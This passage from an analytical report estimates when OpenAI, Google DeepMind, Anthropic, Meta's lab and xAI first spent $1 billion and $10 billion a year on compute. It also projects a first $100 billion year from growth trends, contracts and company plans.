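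One line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent, supports a higher estimate. The line, "Alphabet-level activities", is mostly shared AI research and development but also includes legal, personnel and philanthropic costs. It was $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent about 42% of its R&D budget on compute in 2025. The same share of Alphabet's 2025 figure would be about $7 billion, excluding the cost of serving Gemini to users.

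That proportion is probably too high for a company with such cheap chips. Still, the two estimates together suggest perhaps a one-in-three chance that DeepMind also passed $10 billion in 2025. Even if it did, the first crossing year would still be 2025, the same year OpenAI crossed.

A $10 billion year before 2025 is very unlikely. Google's running AI chips came to about 960,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If that total tripled during the year, it averaged about 580,000. At $1.30 an hour per H100-equivalent, a rate that allows for older chips, the whole fleet cost $6.6 billion for the year, including the part that Google rented to outsiders. DeepMind would therefore probably have fallen short of $10 billion even if it had used every chip Google had.

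The first $1 billion year is much harder to call. Epoch AI describes its estimate of DeepMind's share in 2024 as "a fairly unprincipled guess", and estimates for earlier years also require a guess about the growth rate. If DeepMind's fleet tripled every year while chips got 30% cheaper for the same performance, its compute cost about $1.3 billion in 2023 and $0.5 billion in 2022. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two. Alphabet's accounts make 2023 plausible, since $1 billion would have been only 11% of the amount reported under "Alphabet-level activities" that year.

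Another reason to doubt 2022 is that Google didn't merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab, until 2023. Before then, they would count as two divisions under the rule, and it is less likely that either spent $1 billion alone. DeepMind may well have reached $1 billion before OpenAI did, but probably in the same calendar year.

### Meta's chips and Meta's lab

In early 2025, before its shift toward frontier AI, Meta told investors that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes recommendation systems. Outside estimates, including one by SemiAnalysis for the chips Meta added in 2025, suggest a roughly even split between the core business and the frontier lab. Epoch AI weighs both and estimates the frontier lab's share at about 52%, with a range from 33% to 81%.

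About 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the lab used about 890,000 of those. Rented capacity added a little, but much less than the reported contracts suggested. Meta's deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius come to about $7 billion to $8 billion a year at full size. But CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 list only two customers above 10% of revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, a third of what the contract would eventually bring in a year.

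Epoch AI estimates that the lab had between 0.6 million and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The same calculation as for DeepMind gives about a 5% chance that the lab had more compute than OpenAI.

The lab was even less likely to have spent $10 billion in 2025. Its fleet averaged about 540,000 H100-equivalents over the year. Judging from the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a gigawatt, owning Nvidia chips costs about $1.10 per H100-equivalent-hour, so the fleet cost about $5 billion. Reaching $10 billion would have taken nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice the cost per chip.

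Meta's purchases in 2024 are the best evidence for an earlier date. Meta announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and built a cluster of 100,000 late in the year. Running the two smaller clusters for all of 2024 would have cost about $0.6 billion, and the large one arrived too late to add much, so the disclosed clusters alone don't reach $1 billion.

Epoch AI's broader estimate gives Meta's lab 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which would mean a cost of nearly $2 billion if the fleet tripled that year. The low end of the range gives just over $0.9 billion. Meta's lab therefore probably first spent $1 billion in 2024. The same method gives $0.8 billion for 2023, so the lab could have reached $1 billion that year, but there is no good reason to put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

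### xAI from SpaceX's accounts

xAI's costs are easier to pin down, thanks to two mergers. The company bought X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). When SpaceX went public that summer, it had to publish accounts for an AI segment containing both xAI and X, going back to 2023.

Those accounts rule out $10 billion in 2025. SpaceX's *S-1/A* puts the segment's total costs that year at $9.56 billion, including advertising staff, legal bills and restructuring at X. Depreciation on AI chips rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, and infrastructure and cloud computing costs rose by $1.85 billion. Adding these increases to a 2024 base of perhaps $0.6 billion to $1 billion gives compute costs of $4.1 billion to $4.5 billion, less than half of the segment's total.

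The Memphis data centres support that figure. Colossus 1 had its first 100,000 chips running in September 2024 and a second 100,000 by February 2025. The first 110,000 chips of Colossus 2 were running by October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's total fleet grew from 203,000 to 635,000 H100-equivalents over 2025. At $1.10 per H100-equivalent per hour, the average fleet cost about $3.7 billion for the year.

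xAI probably fell just short of $1 billion in 2024. The segment's entire R&D expense was $1.18 billion, salaries included, and Colossus had been running for only four months. In 2023, the first year of xAI's existence, R&D was $186 million. That makes 2025 the likely year of its first billion, two years after OpenAI's.

xAI's $10 billion year could be 2026 or 2027. The segment spent $2.4 billion on R&D in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $9.6 billion. But the rule excludes the capacity that SpaceX has rented to Anthropic since May, and Google has agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from October for $920 million a month. xAI's remaining fleet probably averages around 0.9 million H100-equivalents in 2026, at a cost of about $8.7 billion.

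| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% range) | Compute cost in 2025 | First $1 billion year | First $10 billion year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25 million to 2.19 million | About $16 billion | 2023 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01 million to 2.55 million | About $8 billion ($4.5 billion to $13 billion) | Probably 2023 | 2025 or 2026 |
| Anthropic | 0.84 million to 1.72 million | $7.3 billion | 2024 | 2026 |
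| Meta's frontier lab | 0.61 million to 1.64 million | About $5 billion | Probably 2024 | Probably 2026 |
| xAI | 0.59 million to 0.79 million | About $4 billion | Probably 2025 | 2026 or 2027 |

DeepMind and Meta's lab get 2026 dates because of the chips they already had. Running only their year-end fleets through 2026 would cost DeepMind up to $14 billion and Meta's lab about $9.6 billion, and both companies were still adding hardware quickly.

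### The answer by capital expenditure

Total capital expenditure gives very different dates. According to the companies' annual accounts, Google first spent more than $10 billion on property and equipment in 2014, Amazon in 2017, and Microsoft and Meta in 2018. All four passed that mark years before ChatGPT existed, and Google did so before its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They were building ordinary data centres, offices and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

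Amazon clearly passed $100 billion in capital expenditure in 2025, spending about $130 billion. Microsoft passed it in calendar 2025 only if equipment obtained through finance leases is counted along with cash purchases. Google and Meta were below $100 billion in 2025 but on course to pass it in 2026. *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (Goldman, 2026) puts the four companies' combined capital expenditure at just over $200 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. Their combined total could exceed $700 billion in 2026.

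Much of this money bought computing for others. Amazon's data-centre campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Microsoft's spending included data centres for OpenAI, and Google's and Meta's included chips for cloud customers and recommendation systems. Meta's statement about its core business leaves the share of its AI spending that went to recommendation systems very uncertain. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of capital expenditure was for AI and 51% was for the core business, recommendation systems could have taken as little as 30% of the AI money, or far more.

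Capital expenditure leaves out leases, which are also large. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the largest technology companies have more than half a trillion dollars of data-centre leases off their balance sheets.

A fairer measure would count only the hardware bought for a group's own AI lab. By that measure, Meta might have reached $10 billion in 2024. It owned about 830,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If it bought two-thirds of them in 2024 at $35,000 each, roughly what xAI paid per chip for Colossus, and 45% went to the lab, the lab's share cost nearly $9 billion. Small changes to those assumptions would put the total over $10 billion.

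xAI is better documented. Colossus took about $6 billion of capital expenditure in 2024, and Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* gives $12.7 billion for AI data centres and chips in 2025. xAI therefore passed $10 billion by capital expenditure in the same year that OpenAI passed it by compute cost, with a compute bill only about a quarter as large.

SpaceX's AI capital expenditure kept rising in 2026, from $7.72 billion in the first quarter (Morningstar, *SpaceX’s IPO filing*) to $16.4 billion in the third (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*). Analysts expected about $70 billion for the whole company that year (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That total includes rockets and satellites, and a growing share of the AI spending is for tenants.

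No lab's own share has reached $100 billion on this measure. If Google had spent the four groups' average of $175 billion in 2026 and put all of it into AI computing, DeepMind's 46% share would have been about $80 billion.

### Crossing years by measure

Two measures had passed $100 billion by December 2026: the total capital expenditure of a technology group, and commitments to buy compute in future years. The Context (2026) describes a ten-year Anthropic commitment to Amazon's cloud worth more than $100 billion, and sentinel-dkg lists a report of plans to spend about $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips over five years. OpenAI probably passed $100 billion in commitments earlier, in 2025, when it signed a series of large cloud contracts, including $22 billion worth with CoreWeave.

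The table gives the earliest crossing by any company on each measure.

| Measure | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's compute cost in a calendar year (main measure) | 2023 | 2025 | Not reached | About 80% for $1 billion, above 95% for $10 billion |
| Research and training compute only | 2023 | 2026 | Not reached | Moderate for $1 billion, high for $10 billion |
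| Compute cost, run rate | Late 2022 or early 2023 | Around New Year 2025 | Probably not reached | Moderate |
| One training run | Possibly 2026 | Not reached | Not reached | Low for $1 billion |
| Capital expenditure for a group's own AI lab | 2023 or earlier | 2024 or 2025 | Not reached | Low for $1 billion, moderate for $10 billion |
| Total capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft | Before 2010 | 2014 (Google) | 2025 (Amazon) | High |
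| One developer's commitments for future years | Not established | 2025 at the latest | 2026 at the latest, probably 2025 | High for the latest dates |

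## Projecting the hundred-billion-dollar year from growth rates

The simplest forecast of the first $100 billion year assumes that compute spending keeps multiplying by the same factor every year. In November 2026, You estimated that factor at about four for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. If both trends hold through 2027, OpenAI will spend about $150 billion that year and Anthropic about $144 billion. Both could grow more slowly and still reach $100 billion that year, as long as OpenAI's annual spending doubles and Anthropic's grows about 2.75-fold a year.

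### Fitting a trend to a few annual bills

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a constant factor each year, so its natural logarithm follows a straight line. Fitting the trend means finding the line closest to the logarithms of the data. If that line rises by *b* a year, the annual growth factor is *e* to the power *b*.

Anthropic's annual compute bills were $0.43 billion, $2.4 billion and $7.33 billion from 2023 to 2025, and the middle of the likely range for 2026 is about $32.5 billion. The best-fitting line through the natural logarithms of these four figures rises by 1.41 a year, which means the bill grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. Extending the line gives $134 billion for 2027.

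You's summary compares Anthropic's 2023 bill with its annualised bill for the third quarter of 2026. Calculating a growth rate from them requires a date for each. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, place annual totals on 1 July, because a year's spending is centred near the middle of the year. With that convention, Anthropic's spending grew 4.2-fold a year. Dating the 2023 bill to 31 December instead would give 5.6-fold.

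There is less evidence for OpenAI's trend. The 2023 estimate doesn't count, because it already assumes threefold growth. The other annual bills ($6.8 billion, $16 billion and the $50 billion expected for 2026) imply 2.7-fold growth a year. OpenAI's data-centre power grew slightly more than threefold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so threefold growth is a reasonable assumption, if a little high.

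### From a run rate to a year's total

How far a run rate overstates a growing company's annual total depends on how fast spending grows. Suppose the run rate on 31 December is *R* and spending grows by a factor of *G* a year. A fraction *s* of a year earlier, the run rate was *R* × *G*^(−*s*). Adding up the whole year gives

total = *R* × ∫₀¹ *G*^(−*s*) d*s* = *R* × (1 − 1/*G*) ÷ ln *G*

For threefold growth, the year's total is 0.667 ÷ 1.099 = 61% of the closing run rate. For fourfold growth, it is 0.75 ÷ 1.386 = 54%. As a rough check on the fourfold case, the run rates in the middle of each quarter are 30%, 42%, 59% and 84% of the closing rate, which average 54%.

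The formula also works on real data, at least when growth is smooth. *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) reports that industry-wide AI revenue was $188 billion in the twelve months to October and was then running at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times the rate a year before. The formula predicts $183 billion for the twelve-month total. It is less accurate for Anthropic's compute spending. The company spent $21.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, about 10% less than predicted, because so much of the growth came in the last quarter.

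For spending over the past twelve months to total $100 billion, the run rate has to reach $165 billion if it triples each year or $185 billion if it quadruples. Growing from a $100 billion run rate to those levels takes ln(1.65) ÷ ln 3 = 0.45 years and ln(1.85) ÷ ln 4 = 0.44 years respectively, or a little over five months. Because the threshold applies to calendar years, a developer has to reach a $100 billion run rate by about mid-July to spend $100 billion that year. A developer that reaches that rate in October 2027 will most likely have its first $100 billion year in 2028.

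(Run rates that companies announce need extra care. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.)

### OpenAI from its 2026 bill

If OpenAI's compute spending triples every year at a steady rate and totals $50 billion in 2026, its annualized run rate at the end of that year will be $50 billion ÷ 0.607 = $82 billion. On the same trend, the run rate passes $100 billion in early March 2027, and the trailing twelve-month total does so in mid-August. Spending for calendar year 2027 passes $100 billion in early October and reaches $150 billion by the end of December.

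A company whose compute spending grew quickly in 2026 starts 2027 at a high rate, so its annual total can double without its rate of spending doubling during the year. If OpenAI held its spending at the December 2026 rate, it would spend $82 billion in 2027. To reach $100 billion, its rate of spending would have to rise by only 46% over the year.

But nobody has reported that $82 billion, and OpenAI's losses suggest a somewhat lower figure. Landymore gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, on revenue that The Wall Street Journal put at about $10 billion, which implies operating costs of about $20.9 billion. Even if all of that had gone to compute, OpenAI would have been spending about $84 billion a year, so it can't have reached a rate of $100 billion a year by then.

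Compute was probably a little over half of those costs. Epoch AI's *Yafah Edelman* lists a finding that compute made up 54% to 62% of costs at three AI companies, and Anthropic's share in the first nine months of 2026 was 55%. That range would put OpenAI's compute spending at $11.3 billion to $13.0 billion for the quarter. Revenue rose by around 50% from the second quarter, when the loss was $10.1 billion, so total costs grew by about 25%. If compute spending grew at that pace all year, OpenAI will spend $42 billion to $48 billion on compute in 2026 and end the year at an annual rate of $63 billion to $72 billion.

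The $50 billion figure for 2026 is believable but looks slightly high, unless compute takes about 65% of OpenAI's costs. Threefold growth from the lower starting point still gives $115 billion to $132 billion in 2027, but leaves less room for growth to slow. To reach $100 billion that year, OpenAI's rate of spending would have to rise between 1.9-fold and 2.4-fold during 2027, compared with 1.46-fold if it spent $50 billion in 2026.

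### Anthropic from its latest quarter

Anthropic's filing makes it possible to start from a recent quarter instead of an annual total. The $9.86 billion it spent in the third quarter is $39.5 billion at an annual rate, centred on mid-August, 0.378 years before 1 January 2027. Its total for 2027 is then

39.5 × *G*^0.378 × (*G* − 1) ÷ ln *G* billion dollars

where the second factor carries the run rate forward to New Year and the third turns it into a year's spending. At fourfold growth, that is 39.5 × 1.69 × 2.16 = $144 billion.

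| Growth a year from mid-August 2026 | Run rate on 1 January 2027 | Total for 2027 | Total for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | $67 billion | $144 billion | $577 billion |
| Threefold | $60 billion | $109 billion | $327 billion |
| 2.75-fold | $58 billion | $100 billion | $275 billion |
| Twofold | $51 billion | $74 billion | $148 billion |

At fourfold growth, Anthropic's run rate passes $100 billion in mid-April 2027, about six weeks after OpenAI's does on its own trend. At threefold growth, it passes $100 billion in late June, only a few weeks before the mid-July deadline.

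The 2.75-fold rate applies to spending from mid-August onward. At that rate, annual spending would rise 3.2-fold, from about $31.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2027. Anthropic's annual compute bill grew threefold in 2025 and will have grown four- to fivefold in 2026, so the required increase is close to its 2025 growth and below its 2026 growth.

### How well the trends hold up

Three or four annual figures are too few to estimate a growth rate precisely. The usual 95% interval for Anthropic's annual growth factor runs from 2.9 to 5.7. For OpenAI, with only three points, it runs from no growth to almost eightfold growth. Extending Anthropic's trend to 2027 adds more error, and even an 80% interval around the $134 billion forecast runs from $80 billion to $224 billion. If anything, these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 2026 estimates as known and assume that growth is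 exponential. In May 2026, Epoch AI also thought there was too little evidence for stable trendlines.

Anthropic's growth also includes some catching up with OpenAI, which it started far behind. That source of growth ends once Anthropic takes the lead. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) deals with this by adding the two companies' revenue together. Combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in about the first eight months of 2026.

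OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute spending was about $9 billion in 2024 and $23 billion in 2025, and is on course for about $82 billion in 2026, an average of threefold growth a year. So catching up explains some of the gap between fourfold and threefold growth, but the pair's spending is still growing fast enough for one of them to reach $100 billion in 2027. If they spend $200 billion between them that year, at least one must have spent at least $100 billion, whichever company is ahead. That would take 2.4-fold growth from 2026.

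Using the third quarter as Anthropic's starting point raises the forecast. At fourfold annual growth, a quarterly bill should rise by 41%, but Anthropic's rose by 77%, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The likely cause is the $5.0 billion of costly short-term capacity. SpaceX received almost exactly that amount in the quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, though neither company's filing connects the two figures.

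Starting from the second quarter instead, fourfold growth gives $115 billion for 2027, and Anthropic needs 3.6-fold growth to reach $100 billion. Keeping the third quarter but removing the estimated $1.4 billion premium for short-term compute gives $124 billion, and Anthropic needs 3.2-fold growth. Threefold growth, which just crosses the threshold in the table, falls short in both cases. The premium counts toward the threshold in any year Anthropic pays it, so removing it makes sense only if cheaper capacity replaces the short-term compute early in 2027. That could happen, since Cape Fear Advisors reports that after initial periods ending in January and March, either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice. Until then the bill could also rise, because the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

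All these calculations assume that growth doesn't slow as the bills get larger, but eventually it must. Fourfold annual growth from $144 billion in 2027 would take Anthropic's bill past the world's current economic output in 2032. According to You and Bye, it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue to grow by over 100% a year, and both companies are already far beyond that.

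Growth can also slow abruptly. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then settled at about 70% growth a year, so extending the 2023 rate by one year would have given a forecast more than double the actual sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023.

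The two companies' compute bills show no such slowdown yet, and both grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, however. The third quarter added $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion in the second, and was the first on record to add fewer dollars than the quarter before. Cape Fear Advisors projects revenue of $82 billion over the following four quarters if the slowdown continues and $194 billion if revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's pace. If compute kept costing 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would spend a little under $50 billion or a little over $110 billion in the year to September 2027. The lower figure is less than the roughly $70 billion of commitments due in that period, so in that case compute spending would probably slow less than revenue.

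Early signs of a slowdown have misled people before. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that Anthropic's revenue growth seemed to have dropped from tenfold to sevenfold a year, but its annualised revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter. Azhar points out that the 45% quarterly growth many took for a stall is about the pace of the whole AI market and still amounts to more than fourfold growth a year.

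### If growth halves after 2026

If both companies stay on trend until the end of 2026 and spending then takes twice as long to double, threefold growth becomes 1.73-fold (the square root of three) and fourfold growth becomes twofold. The table applies this slowdown to the starting points above.

| Starting point | Run rate at the end of 2026 | 2027 on trend | 2027 with growth halved | 2028 with growth halved |
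|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from a $50 billion bill for 2026 | $82 billion | $150 billion | $110 billion | $190 billion |
| OpenAI, estimated from its quarterly costs | $63 billion to $72 billion | $115 billion to $132 billion | $84 billion to $96 billion | $145 billion to $167 billion |
| Anthropic, from its third-quarter bill | $67 billion | $144 billion | $96 billion | $192 billion |
| Anthropic, without the short-term premium | $57 billion | $124 billion | $82 billion | $165 billion |

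If growth stays on trend, annual spending passes $100 billion in 2027 from every starting point. If growth halves, only OpenAI passes $100 billion that year, and only if it spends $50 billion in 2026. Otherwise, the first crossing moves to 2028. Anthropic's projected $96 billion is close enough to the threshold that the timing of the slowdown matters a great deal. If the same twofold growth had begun in mid-August, its 2027 total would be $74 billion.

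Spending would still reach $100 billion in 2027 if halving growth meant only halving the percentage, so that 200% a year became 100% and 300% became 150%. OpenAI would spend $119 billion that year if projected from the higher starting point, and Anthropic would spend $109 billion if projected from its third-quarter bill.

For the first $100 billion year to come after 2028, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have to slow much more sharply, unless one of them cut its spending outright. Starting from $82 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by less than about 14% a year in both 2027 and 2028. The limit is about 36% if OpenAI starts from the bottom of its lower range, and about 31% for Anthropic, starting from $67 billion.

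## Projecting the hundred-billion-dollar year from contracts and company plans

If past growth continued, OpenAI and Anthropic would both spend more than $100 billion on compute in 2027. Their contracts and plans make that much less certain. For 2027, most readings of OpenAI's plans put its compute spending at $80 billion to $100 billion, and the agreements Anthropic had signed by November 2026 come to about $75 billion. OpenAI would spend well over $100 billion in 2028 unless its new capacity ran about a year late.

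### How a contract becomes a yearly bill

Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The supplier then prepares the data centres, installs the chips and hands over the capacity in stages. The customer normally starts paying for each stage when it is ready to use, so the announced value of a contract is a poor guide to spending in any one year.

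Suppose a developer signs a $100 billion contract for two gigawatts. The supplier delivers four equal stages, six months apart, starting on 1 January. The developer pays $5 billion a year for each stage and keeps it for five years.

| Year | Bill if every stage is on time | Bill if every stage is six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2 | $17.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
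| 3 to 5 | $20 billion a year | $20 billion a year |
| 6 | $12.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| 7 | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

Spreading a $100 billion contract evenly over five years gives $20 billion a year, nearly three times the actual first-year bill. A six-month delay cuts that first bill by two-thirds but leaves the total unchanged. For developers whose contracts are mostly new, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, delays will therefore mainly affect spending in the next year or two.

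Contracts also differ in how much the customer has to pay. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon set a minimum and include a true-up, so Anthropic pays the difference if it buys less, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The $22.4 billion in OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave is a ceiling and guarantees CoreWeave no revenue, according to the Bernstein analysis described in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

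Rights to cancel matter just as much, and Anthropic's rental of Colossus is the clearest case. Press reports valued the original deal at up to $45 billion, which is 36 months at the full rate of $1.25 billion a month. The fee was lower in May and June 2026, while the capacity came online, according to the prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026). But either side can leave on 90 days' notice, and 90 days' rent at the full rate is $3.75 billion, or 8% of the reported value. At the increased rate of about $3.1 billion a month, the deal could add $37 billion to Anthropic's bill for 2027 if it runs all year, or less than half of that if either side cancels early in the year.

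### What OpenAI and Anthropic have signed

OpenAI had signed contracts worth $730.4 billion by mid-November 2026, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which adds up announced deals at face value. Nearly all of that is with three suppliers: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. These contracts usually run five to eight years. They total $688 billion, the same amount for which AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of it OpenAI could avoid paying. The other $42.4 billion is with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras, and OpenAI can cancel part of it.

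Spread evenly over five to eight years, $688 billion comes to $86–138 billion a year. That is a fair guess at the annual cost of these deals once the suppliers have delivered everything, but it is too high for 2027, when much of the capacity will still be under construction.

Anthropic's terms are better known because of its filing. Its three largest cloud contracts have these minimums:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
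|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic can leave these contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also drop any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. According to capefearadvisors, Anthropic has a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets delivery milestones, which gives Anthropic a further reason to want Amazon to deliver on time.

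The three minimums average about $34 billion a year, less than Anthropic's annualised bill in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest of its commitments are leases. Leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started grew from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion six months later, and the latest filing lists estimated future payments of $451.2 billion on such leases.

Anthropic's strategy is to lease buildings early and choose the chips later, so its commitments may include some buildings but not yet the chips to fill them. Because chips cost more than buildings, the signed total for years well ahead probably understates what Anthropic will spend if it fills the space.

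### OpenAI's plan to 2030

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By late July the figure was $750 billion, as Hess reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026). A presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That total is 43% higher than the February figure.

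Some of that growth may reflect a change in definition. Stan points out that the February figure covered "compute" and the last one "computing power and infrastructure". Partners also finance much of the construction. If the $856 billion includes the up-front cost of buildings that OpenAI will pay for gradually, its compute cost for those five years is below that figure.

If OpenAI follows the plan, it will spend more than $100 billion in at least one year. If it spends $50 billion in 2026, it has $806 billion left for the next four years, an average of just over $200 billion a year. The total doesn't determine which year would be the first above $100 billion, because OpenAI could spend either $90 billion or $130 billion in 2027 and still reach $856 billion by the end of 2030.

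The simplest way to fill in the missing years is to assume that the annual bill grows by a constant factor *g*:

50 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴) = 856

The solution is *g* = 1.645, or growth of about 65% a year. The table applies the same method to the earlier totals, assuming they also cover 2026 to 2030.

| Stated total | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $72 billion | $105 billion | $220 billion |
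| $750 billion | $79 billion | $123 billion | $304 billion |
| $856 billion | $82 billion | $135 billion | $366 billion |

All three totals give a first $100 billion year in 2028. Constant growth puts most of any increase into the final years, so a total through 2030 is weak evidence about spending in 2027. Adding $256 billion to the plan raised the 2027 figure by only $10 billion.

The $82 billion for 2027 also looks too low. On its past trend, OpenAI would end 2026 spending at that annual rate, so a bill of that size in 2027 would mean no growth from January to December. Its quarterly costs suggest a lower year-end rate of $63 billion to $72 billion, but even then spending would have to grow by only about 30% to 65% during 2027. The bill for 2030, by contrast, would be $366 billion, more than the $350 billion of revenue that the same presentation forecast for that year. A plan with more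 spending in the early years and less in the last one would be more plausible.

### Bernstein's lower total

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's disclosed agreements would cost $614 billion through 2030, with spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. He assumed every contract would run on schedule. The $614 billion total is $242 billion below OpenAI's own plan, so more than a quarter of the plan may depend on deals that OpenAI has yet to sign or disclose.

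The lower total suggests a higher bill for 2027. If 2031 is the peak, no earlier year can exceed $184 billion, so the spending can't be concentrated in 2030 as it is in the table. A straight line from $50 billion in 2026 to $184 billion in 2031 adds up to only $518 billion through 2030, which is $96 billion short, so spending has to rise faster at first and then level off. One path that fits is $100 billion in 2027, $134 billion in 2028, $157 billion in 2029 and $173 billion in 2030.

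Other paths also fit, including some with only $80 billion in 2027, but it is very hard to avoid reaching $100 billion in a year by 2028. If OpenAI spent less than that in both 2027 and 2028, it would have to spend more than $364 billion over the following two years, and the peak limits that total to $368 billion.

These inferences assume that Bernstein's total starts in 2026 and that its figure for that year is close to $50 billion. It is also a little unclear what the total covers. Spending through 2031 would come to $798 billion, more than the $730.4 billion of signed contracts that AIStockWire counts, so Bernstein must include something that AIStockWire leaves out.

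### OpenAI's planned capacity

OpenAI's capacity gives a different answer. Outside forecasts put it at 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Suppose it starts 2027 with 5.5 gigawatts and ends the year with 12. With steady percentage growth, the average for the year is

(12 − 5.5) ÷ ln(12 ÷ 5.5) = 8.3 gigawatts

At $14.2 billion per gigawatt-year, the price OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, the bill is $118 billion, which is $36 billion more than the constant-growth estimate.

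The two methods disagree mostly because they start from different points. The constant-growth method starts from 2026 as a whole, when OpenAI averaged about 3.5 gigawatts. The capacity method starts from December, when OpenAI should have far more. At $14.2 billion per gigawatt, $82 billion pays for an average of 5.8 gigawatts in 2027, so a company that began the year with 5.5 gigawatts could add almost no capacity.

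The rest comes from how quickly the capacity arrives, and the 12 gigawatts is the least certain number in the calculation. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Parekh. If its capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 5.5 gigawatts to 30 at the end of 2030, it would have only 8.4 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Capacity would then average 6.9 gigawatts in 2027 and cost about $97 billion.

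The capacity target and the $856 billion can be reconciled. On that steady path, OpenAI would use about 58 gigawatt-years from 2027 through 2030. Spread over that use, the remaining $806 billion comes to $14.0 billion per gigawatt-year, almost exactly the 2025 price, and the 2027 bill would be $96 billion. If capacity instead jumped to 12 gigawatts in 2027 and then grew steadily to 30, OpenAI would use about 67 gigawatt-years. The same money would then come to only $12.0 billion per gigawatt-year, and the 2027 bill would be $100 billion.

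If the five-year budget is fixed, a faster build-out hardly changes the bill for 2027, because the same money has to cover more capacity. The estimate depends more on what "by 2030" means. If OpenAI meant to have 30 gigawatts at the start of 2030 and added none during that year, the estimate for 2027 would be about $81 billion.

### A check against OpenAI's cash forecast

OpenAI's newest forecasts cover 2027 separately, so they are more useful here than a five-year total. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue to rise from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, figures that come from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

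A company's total outlay is roughly its revenue plus its cash burn:

- 2026: $35 billion + $45 billion = $80 billion
- 2027: $105 billion + $40 billion = $145 billion

If OpenAI spent $50 billion on compute in 2026, that would be 62.5% of its total outlay. The same share of the $145 billion it expects to spend in 2027 is $91 billion. OpenAI would pass $100 billion that year only if it spent at least 69% of its outlay on compute, or if its total outlay were larger than it expects.

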